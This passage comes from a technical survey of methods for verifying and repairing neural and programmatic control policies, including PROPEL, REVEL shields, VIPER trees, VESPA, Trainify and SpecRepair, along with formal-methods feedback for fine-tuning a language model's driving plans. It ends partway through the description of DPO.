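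A program this short is also easy to correct by hand. The braking program in the first section doubles the stopping distance on wet roads only above 20 metres per second, although the specification requires this at every speed. An engineer could fix it by deleting "and speed > 20". If the program's output were a brake pressure, the next combined policy would include the fix from the start, since the program supplies one of the two terms in the sum. But the gradient steps only reduce the cost J, so they could undo the fix if J gives more weight to speed than to safety. The PROPEL experiments did not test such edits.

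### What the projection error measures

Verma and colleagues proved a bound on how far PROPEL's programs are from the best one. For the programs π₁, …, π_T from T rounds,

expected average of J(π_t) − J(π\*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β),

where π\* is the best program in the language, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, β bounds their bias, and ε is the projection error. The O hides constant factors. With more rounds, 1/T shrinks and the bound approaches σ√ε + β. The errors of separate rounds don't accumulate, but more rounds cannot remove them either. Halving the contribution of the projection error requires making ε four times smaller.

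ε is the distance between the program that the search found and the closest program in the language, not the distance between the program and the combined policy it imitates. If the language allowed only constant outputs, the search could easily find the best constant, and ε would be zero even though the program ignored nearly everything the network had learned. The bound would still hold, because π\* would be a constant too. A small projection error therefore doesn't imply high fidelity, and the bound doesn't measure how well the network performs.

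The proof also assumes that J is convex, meaning that a policy that averages the outputs of two others never has a higher J than the average of their two values. Driving violates this assumption because one policy may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, while their average drives straight into it. Verma and colleagues also bounded ε in terms of the number of runs used for imitation, but that bound has no term for the possibility that the search misses the best-fitting program.

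### Lap times and crashes in a racing simulator

The main experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with 29 sensor inputs and five tracks. The neural baseline was DDPG, a standard algorithm for training neural policies. The main baseline for programs was NDPS, which imitates a trained DDPG network once. PROPEL normally started from a hand-written controller that was very slow (313 seconds per lap on G-Track) but never crashed. Verma and colleagues also tried starting it from DDPG networks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 runs, with the crash rate in brackets. "None" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

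| Track | DDPG network | NDPS program | PROPEL from hand-written controller | PROPEL from DDPG network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 97.8 (12%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 108.1 (8%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 140.5 (48%) |
| Ruudskogen | none (68%) | none (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | none (68%) |
| Alpine-2 | none (92%) | none (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | none (92%) |

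On the two hardest tracks, PROPEL succeeded only when it started from the hand-written controller, so its success there is largely due to the starting program. Comparing NDPS with the last column shows the effect of alternating more clearly, because both start from DDPG networks. Alternating reduced lap times by 10% to 15% on the first three tracks. It also reduced crashes on two of them, but on Aalborg the crash rate rose from 40% to 48%, a difference of two runs.

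The programs were still slower than the networks on those three tracks. When Verma and colleagues used regression trees instead of programs, PROPEL's lap times on the first two fell to 78.3 and 79.4 seconds, about as fast as the networks or faster. The programs were therefore probably slower because of the limits of their language rather than because of the alternation.

PROPEL outputs the final program, and its results include no figures for the combined policy. The results show that a network can improve a program over several rounds, but not that the program improves the network.

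### A verified shield around an unverified network

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, adapted PROPEL to tasks in which the agent must stay safe even while it is learning. Their method, REVEL, doesn't add the two outputs. It uses the network's action if that action passes a safety check, and otherwise the action of a simple symbolic policy g, known as the shield:

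h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

P#(s, a) is the set of states that could follow action a in state s, according to a worst-case model of the environment. The set φ contains every starting state and no unsafe states. If the shield acts in any state in φ, the next state is also in φ.

Suppose the braking vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle on a wet road, where its stopping distance is speed²/8, and φ contains the states in which the gap is at least that long. At 16 metres per second, the vehicle needs 32 metres to stop. If the gap is 34 metres and the network outputs "no brake", the gap will be 32.4 metres a tenth of a second later, so the check allows the action. A second "no brake" would reduce the gap to 30.8 metres, which is too short, so the shield brakes instead. Braking reduces the speed to 15.6 metres per second and the gap to 30.8 metres, slightly more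 than the 30.4 metres the vehicle now needs.

The proof is by induction. The agent starts in φ, and each action keeps it there, either because the action passed the check or because the shield chose it. What this proves is narrower than "the network is safe":

- It covers the combined policy h and the shield g. Nobody verifies the network f alone, and removing the shield removes the guarantee.
- In the experiments, it covers a fixed number of time steps.
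- It assumes that the real environment never does anything that P# rules out. Anderson and colleagues built each worst-case model by hand from the physics of the task.

REVEL also needs an initial hand-written shield and a proof that it is safe. Each round begins by training a network to imitate the current shield, a step called lifting. Gradient steps then improve the network while g and φ stay fixed. Finally, REVEL projects the combined policy onto a new shield, which must be provably safe and similar to that policy.

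Shields are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and use one linear formula in each. To improve a shield, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a formula to each part. Before each fitting step, it finds a range of coefficients around the current ones within which every formula is provably safe. If the step takes the coefficients outside this range, the algorithm moves them back. Only linear formulas need verification, which matters because the best tools of the time could not verify a single network from these tasks within half an hour.

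### Safety during training and the network's own behaviour

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks against DDPG with a penalty for unsafe states, and against constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to limit safety violations. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement on eight tasks. In adaptive cruise control, where the agent follows another car as closely as it safely can, DDPG averaged 4 violations per training run and CPO averaged 673. REVEL performed similarly to DDPG or better on seven tasks.

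REVEL also did better on four tasks than a version that kept the original shield throughout, which is evidence that updating the shield helps. In cruise control, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash. However, updating the shield took up 87% of the running time on average, excluding two tasks with simple safety requirements.

The shield makes a network harder to repair because, when it takes over, the action no longer depends on the network, so that step provides no gradient for improving it. The network therefore gets the least training in situations where its own choice would have been dangerous, which are the ones that targeted retraining would select. Anderson and colleagues' performance bound for the shields accounts for this with an extra term that grows with the probability that the shield takes over.

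A new network can still learn safe behaviour by imitating the shield. A task where a robot has to go around an obstacle gives weak evidence of this. With the fixed shield, the robot's path bent sharply where the shield took over, whereas with REVEL the path was smooth. REVEL's network may have learned to keep clear of the obstacle, though a better shield could also explain the difference. Anderson and colleagues could have tested this by counting violations with the shield switched off, but they don't report doing so.

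### Lifting a synthesised controller into a network

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, used a third kind of symbolic policy, a table that assigns one action to each grid cell of the state space at each time step. A table with thousands of entries isn't very readable, but an algorithm can fill it in directly from a specification.

A network trained on an expert's demonstrations first proposes an action for the centre of each cell. The algorithm then considers this action and others close to it, working backwards from the last time step:

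V_t(q) = the largest value, over these actions u, of Σ T(q′ | q, u) V_{t+1}(q′),

where V_t(q) is the probability of satisfying the specification from cell q at time t, T(q′ | q, u) is the probability of moving to cell q′, and the sum runs over all cells q′. The best action goes into the table. If the average probability of success is too low, Sun and Shoukry lift the table by training a network to reproduce it, train that network further on the expert's demonstrations, and build a new table from the result.

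The method solves the problem of finding correct labels, because the specification and the model together determine a good action for every cell. Like the finite-state controllers of Carr and colleagues, it needs a model of the environment with transition probabilities.

Sun and Shoukry tested whether lifting helps to train a network on a task where a simulated robot had to reach a target within 16 steps while avoiding an obstacle. They trained the network for 50 epochs in each of five rounds, and the tables built after each round had success probabilities of 30%, 64%, 82%, 88% and 90%. A table built from a network trained for 250 epochs without lifting reached only 54%. They described this as clear evidence that lifting helps.

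The result is encouraging, but it has other possible explanations. The percentages are for the tables, and the paper doesn't give the networks' own success rates. The lifted version also had five rounds of table-building, while the baseline had one. Each round can move the actions a little further from the network's first proposal, so some of the gain may come from repeated searching. Sun and Shoukry could have checked this by centring each new search on the previous table, with no network in between.

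Another of their experiments suggests that the breadth of the search matters a great deal. On the same task, a single round reached 55% when the algorithm considered 4 actions per cell and 96% when it considered 100. A wider search lets the table depart further from the network, which increases the bound on the projection error. Departing from the network helped here because the network's actions were often poor, and the table could correct them only by differing from them.

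The speed gains are easier to interpret. On a task of controlling the temperature of five rooms, NNSynth took 319 seconds, while AMYTISS, an existing tool that considers every action, took 34,640 seconds.

Sun and Shoukry's guarantee is uninformative for the robot at this grid size. They bound the difference between the success probabilities in the grid model and the continuous system by w × H × A × L, where w is the width of a cell, H the number of steps, A the size of the state space, and L a measure of how quickly the transition probabilities change between states. For the robot, w × H × A is 0.5 × 16 × 400 = 3,200, and the noise in the task implies an L of about 0.15. The bound is therefore in the hundreds, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A much finer grid would be needed to guarantee anything about the continuous system.

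### What a program cannot express

Projection discards whatever the symbolic form cannot represent. Suppose a network has learned to brake gradually harder, but the language allows only two brake pressures. The program will approximate the curve with a step. In PROPEL and REVEL, the next round builds on that step, so the new network has to learn the curve again. This does no harm if the new network would relearn it anyway, but it is a loss if the first network needed a long time or some luck to find it.

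Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, measured a similar loss. They studied policies that blend many possible programs, each with its own probability, which makes gradient training possible. An earlier method trains the blend and then keeps only the most probable program. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, this reduced the average reward from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. According to their analysis, the change in performance is

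J(program) − J(blend) = E[m × (Q_keep − Q_del)] / (1 − γ),

where J now stands for reward rather than cost, m is the total probability of the discarded programs, Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of what the kept and discarded programs do, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. The loss depends on how much the conversion discards and on how valuable that was. The formula applies to blends of programs, but a similar distinction probably holds for networks. Fidelity measures how often a program departs from the network, not how much those departures cost.

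### What a policy can lose or gain near a program

Hu and colleagues' own method gradually pushes the blend towards a single program during training, so that little remains to discard at the end. On the maze task, the final program scored 220, far better than −224 but still below the unrestricted blend's 363, so staying close to a program lowered the score. On a task where a running robot has to clear hurdles, the final program scored 724 and the unrestricted blend only 250, though the blend's results varied widely over just three runs. Pushing strongly from the start could make training settle on a poor program before it had explored the alternatives.

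The limits of a program can also make a policy more cautious. Verma and colleagues found that PROPEL's programs crashed less often than DDPG networks on tracks not used in training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that programs cope better with unfamiliar tracks because they drive more slowly. They trained DDPG networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed along the track. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the training track, at an average of 77 seconds per lap instead of 54. Of these, 76% completed one unfamiliar track and 69% another, whereas all the networks trained with the original reward crashed on both.

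This weakens the case for making a network more robust by pulling it towards a program, since changing the reward may be a simpler way to achieve the same thing. However, 17 of the 30 slower networks never learned to complete the training track.

Lifting can also fail if the network cannot learn what the program does. In an example from Rajabpour and colleagues, an agent has to find its way through a maze with few walls. FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs, produced a standard search algorithm that solved mazes of any size. A recurrent network scored 0.09 out of 1 even on small ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the program assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. Still, a network trained to imitate such a program would probably lose the systematic record of visited cells that the program depends on.

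### Programs without a neural partner

Some recent work drops the neural policy altogether. Hu and colleagues train the program itself by gradient steps. *EliteTable* (2026) describes a system that improves a policy by editing its source code, including its structure and numerical constants. The paper does not compare this system with neural training under matched conditions, so it is unclear what is lost by dropping the network. Neither method helps someone who needs to repair an existing network.

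The networks that control robots have become larger and more general. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes a tension between this growth, which has made robots more capable, and the confidence people need before deploying them. The programs in PROPEL read a few named sensors and the shields in REVEL are piecewise linear, so both would leave out much of what a large network does. If the network's input is a camera image, someone would first have to supply readable features for the program, as with failure rules for vision networks.

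## Counterexample-guided training without a separate surrogate

When engineers check one model and deploy another, a fault in the first may be missing from the second, and a fix may not carry over. They can avoid both problems by checking the same model that they train or deploy. They can either replace the network with a decision tree as the controller, or keep the network and check it directly.

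### Deploying the extracted tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which extracts a decision tree from a trained neural policy and deploys the tree in place of the network. VIPER is a variant of DAgger, the procedure PROPEL uses to imitate a policy in the states that the imitator visits.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the network alike, but some cost far more than others. Braking needlessly for a tenth of a second on an empty road hardly matters, while failing to brake just before an obstacle does. VIPER therefore gives each state s the weight

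w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s, Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose the expected reward is 100. If the worst action would lower it to 98, the weight is 2. If the worst action would cause a crash and lower it to 0, the weight is 100. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the tree learner sees the second state 50 times as often as the first.

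Bastani and colleagues constructed an environment in which the policy with higher fidelity to the original performs worse. It disagrees with the original in only one state, but that state is critical, so the policy earns no reward. A second policy disagrees in almost every state and still earns nearly the maximum reward.

The weights also make the trees smaller. On the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. The tree's input was easier than the network's: it received seven features, such as the ball's position and velocity, while the network read the screen images.

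### A fault that only the tree had

Existing tools can check trees of this size. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 trial runs. The researchers then wrote the claim that the paddle never misses as linear inequalities and gave them to Z3, a solver that decides whether such inequalities can be violated. Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts close to one side and the paddle keeps moving back and forth and can miss the ball.

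The original network did not make this mistake, though it may have made others that nobody found. The counterexample was therefore spurious for the network, and retraining the network on it would have been wasted effort. But it exposed a real fault in the tree, which was the controller. The researchers fixed the fault by adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. (Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.) Z3 then proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

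A second, much narrower proof concerned CartPole, a standard test problem in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A tree with three nodes achieved a perfect score, but the proof covered only the first 10 steps and relied on a linear approximation of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues left the automatic repair of such trees to future work. Editing a 31-node tree by hand is feasible, but editing one with several hundred nodes would be much harder.

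### Following all the start states at once

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair with a loop that checks a tree, retrains it on the failures, and checks it again. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the trees directly, so the policy was never a network.

For CartPole, the specification requires the pole to stay within about 12 degrees of upright, and the cart within a fixed distance of the centre, for 200 steps. The start state can be any combination of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), each between −0.05 and 0.05. VESPA can't simulate these infinitely many start states one by one, so it follows them together as a box, which gives a range for each number.

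At each step, the tree's conditions cut the box into pieces, and every state in a piece leads to the same action. VESPA applies that action to the whole piece and computes a new box that encloses all the results. In symbols, the set of boxes after step i + 1 is

S_{i+1} = { F(b ∩ R_j, a_j) : b in S_i, j any leaf },

where R_j is the region of states that reach leaf j, a_j is the action at that leaf, and F computes the enclosing box. VESPA drops any box that lies inside another with the same action. If a box extends into the unsafe region, the verdict is "unsafe". If none does within 200 steps, the verdict is "safe".

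The braking tree from the first section illustrates one step. Suppose the road is dry, the speed is 18 to 22 metres per second, and the gap is 40 to 50 metres. The tree tests whether the speed is above 20, which cuts the box in two. In the faster half, the gap is under 60, so the action is "brake". In the slower half, the gap is at least 25, so the action is "no brake". A vehicle in the slower half travels 1.8 to 2 metres in the next tenth of a second, leaving a gap of 38 to 48.2 metres.

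### Why a safe verdict is a proof and an unsafe one may not be

The new box in this example contains states that no vehicle can reach. A vehicle at 18 metres per second covers only 1.8 metres, so its gap is at least 38.2 metres, but the box includes a speed of 18 metres per second with a gap of 38 metres. Boxes cannot represent that the slower vehicles have slightly larger gaps.

This error is always an overestimate, because the boxes contain every reachable state and possibly some others. If no box touches the unsafe region, no reachable state does either, so a safe verdict is a proof. VESPA also rounds every bound outwards so that numerical errors cannot invalidate the proof. An unsafe verdict may be a false alarm, because the part of a box that touches the unsafe region may contain only states that never occur.

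The excess in a single step is tiny, with a median of at most 0.02% of the box's width on CartPole, but it builds up over successive steps. A slightly oversized box can overlap a neighbouring leaf's region, and VESPA must then track an extra piece with a different action.

König and colleagues measured the effect of this on their two test problems. In the other, MountainCarContinuous, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out within 200 steps. There they used zonotopes, symmetric shapes with slanted sides that can express relations such as the one between speed and gap, and divided the start states into thousands of small regions that they checked separately. In a test with a coarser division, 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a start from which the car missed the goal, so false alarms were rare.

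False alarms seem to have been common on CartPole. König and colleagues took the start states behind the first reported violation, divided them into 16 smaller boxes, and repeated the check. In 16 of 21 cases, the violation at that step vanished. They argue that false alarms were too few or too minor to harm the training, because the counterexamples clearly improved it. But training on near-failures could help even if the tree would never have failed there.

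### Starting new episodes where the check failed

The violating states make poor training data. In CartPole, for example, the pole has already fallen too far. VESPA records which actions led to each violating box and applies the physics in reverse to find the region the tree was in some steps earlier. The researchers went back 10 steps on CartPole and all 200 on MountainCarContinuous, where a mistake at the start can decide whether the car reaches the goal.

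The start state of each new training episode then comes from the distribution

D = (1 − p) D₀ + (p/|B|) Σ U(b),

where D₀ is the usual distribution of start states, B is the set of traced-back regions, U(b) is the uniform distribution over region b, and the sum runs over all b in B. With p = 0.5, half the episodes start normally, which keeps the tree from forgetting what it already does well. The other half start in a region from which the check predicted a failure, with every region equally likely whatever its size.

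Carr and colleagues also started new runs from critical states to improve the controllers they extracted from recurrent policies, but they needed another policy to label the right actions. VESPA trains by reinforcement learning, so it uses a reward instead of labels. On CartPole, the researchers added a penalty of 100 for reaching an unsafe state.

### The control without counterexamples

König and colleagues also ran the loop with p = 0, so that every episode started normally. This control used the same number of training steps, penalty and rule for accepting a retrained tree. They ran up to 11 rounds of retraining on CartPole and up to 5 on MountainCarContinuous.

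| | Before | VESPA | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean verified steps after two rounds | 63.8 | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
| CartPole: mean verified steps at the end | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs proved safe | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

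On CartPole, the control needed ten rounds to reach what VESPA reached in two. Among 48 pairs of runs that began with the same tree and random seed, VESPA was ahead in 26 after three rounds and behind in 5. This is good evidence that the counterexamples made retraining more efficient. The final figures are harder to compare because the checker ran out of memory in 40 of the VESPA runs and 26 of the control runs, which is why they appear as "at least" in the table. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

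The evidence from MountainCarContinuous is weaker. Both methods produced a safe tree in 42 of the 60 pairs, and in those pairs VESPA took 2.2 rounds on average and the control took 2.7. VESPA alone succeeded in 11 pairs and the control alone in 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The 12 initial trees also represented only six distinct policies, each in a full and a pruned version.

Retraining made the CartPole trees worse at keeping the pole up for the full 500 steps of the ordinary task. König and colleagues suggest this happened because training episodes ended at step 200. But the control had the same limit and lost only 19 points of return, compared with 73 for VESPA, so training from near-failures probably also lowered the return.

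They also showed that a high return is weak evidence of safety. They checked six CartPole policies with nearly the maximum return, three of them VIPER trees. All six passed a check of the first 10 steps, the length of Bastani and colleagues' proof, but none passed for 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. For one of the VIPER trees, just 12 of 100 million random start states led to real failures, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed them.

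*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022) uses a verifier's output more directly. Its system, Marvel, measures how far the over-approximated set of reachable states extends into the unsafe region, then adjusts a program's parameters to reduce that amount. Because the over-approximation includes states the program cannot reach, Marvel may change a program to remove a false alarm, but the change can still bring the program closer to a proof of safety.

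### A network that receives boxes as input

Checking a neural policy is also difficult because it has infinitely many possible inputs. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) removes this obstacle by dividing the state space into boxes and giving the network the upper and lower limits of the current box instead of the exact state. Suppose the boxes for the braking network each span 1 metre per second of speed and 5 metres of gap. At a speed of 18.4 metres per second and a gap of 31 metres, the network would receive "speed 18 to 19, gap 30 to 35". It would receive the same input, and so give the same output, for every state in that box.

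This makes the network's behaviour finite, so a model checker can analyse it without looking at the weights. For each box, Trainify runs the network once to get the action, computes the range of states that action can lead to, and records every box that overlaps this range as a possible successor. In the example, if the action is "no brake", the gap a tenth of a second later is between 28.1 and 33.2 metres, so the successors are the boxes for 25 to 30 and 30 to 35 metres.

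The checker then continues from the whole of each successor, including a gap of 25 metres, which the vehicle could not have reached in one step. Trainify can therefore raise false alarms too, although its verdicts of safety are proofs. Jin and colleagues did not try to tell false alarms from real violations. Whenever the check failed, they halved the boxes where it had failed, along the variables in the specification, and continued training with the finer boxes. False alarms therefore led to extra rounds of training.

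The counterexamples here determine where the network gets more precise inputs, not which situations it is trained on. A fault may disappear after a split because the network can now output different actions in the two halves, because it has had more training, or because the check has become more precise.

Jin and colleagues compared Trainify with conventional training on six control problems, using 16 combinations of network and specification. Trainify produced a verified network in all 16 cases. The researchers checked the conventionally trained networks with a different verifier, Verisig 2.0, which succeeded in 8 cases. This comparison exaggerates the difference in safety, because Verisig did not support the specification in 6 of the other 8. Simulations of the conventionally trained networks found violations in 3 of the 16 cases.

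The coarser inputs did not noticeably reduce performance. In ten comparisons, the network trained with Trainify had a higher average reward than the conventional one in four cases, the same in four, and a lower one in two. Trainify's checks also took about the same time for large and small networks. On one problem, enlarging the network's two layers from 16 to 200 neurons increased Trainify's checking time from 27 to 29 seconds and Verisig's from 46 to 3,709.

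Trainify cannot check an existing network that takes exact states as input, so it trains new networks rather than repairing existing ones. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten intervals per variable give 10,000 boxes for four variables and 10²⁰ for twenty. Jin and colleagues did not compare their splits with random ones, so the experiments don't show how much the counterexamples contributed. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a later method that also verifies during training and needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks.

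### Penalising the network's own violations

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, repaired ordinary networks without changing their inputs. Their method begins by turning the specification into a function f that is negative exactly when the network violates it. Suppose the braking network gives a score to each action and chooses the higher one. Where the specification requires braking, f could be

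f(x) = score for "brake" − score for "no brake".

An optimisation algorithm searches the inputs covered by the specification for the lowest value of f. If that value is negative, the input is a counterexample, and it is a violation by the network itself. SpecRepair then continues training with the loss

L(θ) + Σ μᵢ max(0, −f(xᵢ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the original training loss, x₁, x₂ and so on are the counterexamples, and each μᵢ starts at 1. If the scores at a counterexample are 0.3 for "brake" and 0.8 for "no brake", f is −0.5 and the penalty is 0.5. Once "brake" has the higher score, the penalty is zero. If the violation survives a round of training, SpecRepair doubles its μ.

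The penalty removes the need for exact labels because the network may give any output the specification allows. Dreossi and colleagues instead added labelled counterexamples to their car detector's training data. Boetius and Leue (2024) list both approaches, along with special network architectures, as ways to remove counterexamples.

The optimisation is fast but can miss violations, so it cannot prove that there are none. Manganaris and colleagues call this kind of search falsification. When SpecRepair's search finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN analyses the network completely. If ERAN finds another violation, training resumes.

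One set of tests used ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each. SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 cases within three hours each, and another tool, nRepair, repaired 29. SpecRepair's repaired networks agreed with the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs, compared with 87.6% for nRepair. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it measures agreement with the unrepaired network because the training data were not public.

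SpecRepair's 28 successes all involved the same requirement, which concerns a distant and much slower aircraft. It failed on all three cases with other specifications, including one that combined five requirements. The results show that SpecRepair can repair one kind of fault in many similar networks, but not that it can enforce a full safety specification.

In other tests, SpecRepair had to guarantee that small changes to a chosen image's pixels would not change its classification. It succeeded for all 100 handwritten digits, but accuracy on test images fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. When it repaired ten digits at once, accuracy fell to 93.1%. With colour photographs it succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6%, probably because the repair also continued the network's ordinary training.

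SpecRepair can check individual decisions but not their consequences over time. For example, it could enforce "brake when the gap is shorter than the stopping distance" but not "never collide". *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) handles behaviour over time by training a neural controller together with a certificate, a function of the state whose properties guarantee that the controller behaves as required. A verifier looks for states that violate the certificate's conditions, and the training loop adds several points near each one to the training data so that the network learns the right behaviour in the whole neighbourhood instead of overfitting to one state.

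### When repair loops terminate

Removing one violation can create another, so a repair loop might run forever. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked when it is certain to stop. They stated the task as

minimise J(θ) subject to f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

where J measures what the repair should preserve, such as accuracy, X is the set of inputs that the specification covers, and f is negative when the network with weights θ violates the specification. X usually contains infinitely many inputs. The loop replaces it with the finite list of counterexamples found so far, solves that easier problem, and asks a verifier for the worst remaining violation.

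If f is linear in x and X has flat sides, the loop always stops, because the worst violation is at a corner of X and X has finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list, every later model has to satisfy the specification there. If X is defined by ranges for five inputs, it has 32 corners, so the loop adds at most 32 counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues proved a similar result for single neurons.

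The argument fails for whole networks, because the worst violation can be anywhere inside X and can move when the weights change. If X is unbounded, the loop may never stop, since the counterexamples can move ever further away. For networks with bounded inputs, the usual case in practice, Boetius and colleagues could not determine in 2023 whether the loop always stops.

The loop may also run forever if the verifier returns an arbitrary violation instead of the worst one. Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single weight θ. The output is θ − x, the specification requires it to be at least 0 for all x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as close to 0 as possible, so the solution is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, and a single repair is enough. But a verifier that accepts any violation could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2.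 Each repair raises θ just enough to remove the latest violation, so θ never reaches 1/2.

This danger did not arise in their experiments. Verifiers that stopped at the first violation usually led to faster repairs of the aircraft and digit networks, because finding the worst violation took more time than it saved in later rounds. Starting with a fast, incomplete search, as SpecRepair does, reduced the time further.

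A loop can also fail because no solution exists. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models from a database index with a method that finds a repair whenever one exists. Under the stricter of two specifications, it repaired 72% of the models, while SpecRepair repaired 58%. The other 28% could not be repaired because no straight line could meet the specification. These results do not cover VESPA, where a round of reinforcement learning may fail to remove the violations it started from. König and colleagues limited the number of rounds.

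### The costs of checking the deployed model

A tree can replace a network only if it can do the task at a manageable size. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but needed 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through a deep tree's calculations, even though each of its paths is a rule.

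Part of the problem is that a tree that copies a particular policy can be much larger than one that solves the task nearly as well. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, describe a maze where the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4, while a policy that takes 13.3 steps fits in a tree of depth 2. Their algorithm searches for the best policy among trees of limited depth, and reduced one tree from 236 internal nodes to 22 while losing less than 1% of its performance. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

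Even small trees can be hard to check over many steps, because each step can cut every box into several pieces. CartPole has only four variables and VESPA's trees were at most seven levels deep, yet the checker ran out of memory on a data-centre graphics processor before it reached 200 steps. The networks SpecRepair repaired were also small, with a few hundred neurons in the aircraft system. The models in these experiments were all far smaller than the general-purpose policies now used in robotics.

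Proofs about behaviour over time also require a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they could check only whether small changes to the input would change the tree's action, not whether the tree could lose. They considered it reasonable to require a model because models exist for most real robots. VESPA and Trainify also assume that an action always has the same result in a given state. A proof for the braking vehicle would therefore assume a particular amount of grip on wet roads and would not apply to a more slippery road.

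## Automata built from a language model's plans

The trees and networks in the previous section were small enough to check directly. A language model has billions of weights, too many for those verifiers, but it can write a plan in a few lines that are easy to turn into an automaton. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) had the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 write several plans for each driving task. They turned each plan into an automaton, counted how many traffic rules the automaton satisfied, and trained the model to prefer the plans with higher counts. The team included Carr and Topcu, who had worked on the finite-state controllers described earlier.

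### Turning right at a traffic light

The automata use a fixed vocabulary of ten conditions, such as "green traffic light" and "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. The model first answers a prompt asking for the steps of a task. A second prompt asks it to rewrite those steps in the fixed vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, it produced roughly this for turning right at a traffic light:

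| Step | First answer | Rewritten in the fixed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch for the traffic light | Observe the green traffic light |
| 2 | If it turns green, move forward | If green traffic light, go straight |
| 3 | Look left for oncoming traffic | Observe car from left |
| 4 | If there is none, check for pedestrians on the right | If no car from left, check pedestrian at right |
| 5 | If it is safe, turn right | If no pedestrian at right, turn right |

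A parser then picks out the conditions and actions and builds an automaton with one state for each step.

Checking the automaton also requires a model of the junction. This is a small hand-written system in which each state lists the conditions that hold, such as a green light and no pedestrians, and the transitions show how they can change. As with Carr's controllers, the model checker examines the automaton and the environment together. There were 15 traffic rules, written in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Rule 5 is

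always: if (car from left or pedestrian at right), then not turn right.

The checker found a violation of this rule. The automaton detects no car from the left and moves on to check for pedestrians. The light then turns red and a car approaches from the left. Step 5 tests only for pedestrians, so the automaton turns right in front of the car. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a plan that tests for the car and the pedestrian in the same step as the turn, and its automaton satisfied all 15 rules.

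The paper mentions only rule 5 here, but rules 9 and 11 forbid the same turn. Making that turn therefore lowers the plan's count by at least three, while a mistake that breaks only one rule lowers it by one.

### Training on preferred plans

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and preference training adjusts the model's weights to make the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. People usually choose the better answer, but here it is the plan that satisfies more rules. If both right-turn plans had come from the same model, they would form a training pair, with the plan that satisfies all 15 rules as the preferred answer. Generating m plans for a task gives up to m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ten plans give up to 45. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs across all tasks.

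They trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(βM), where

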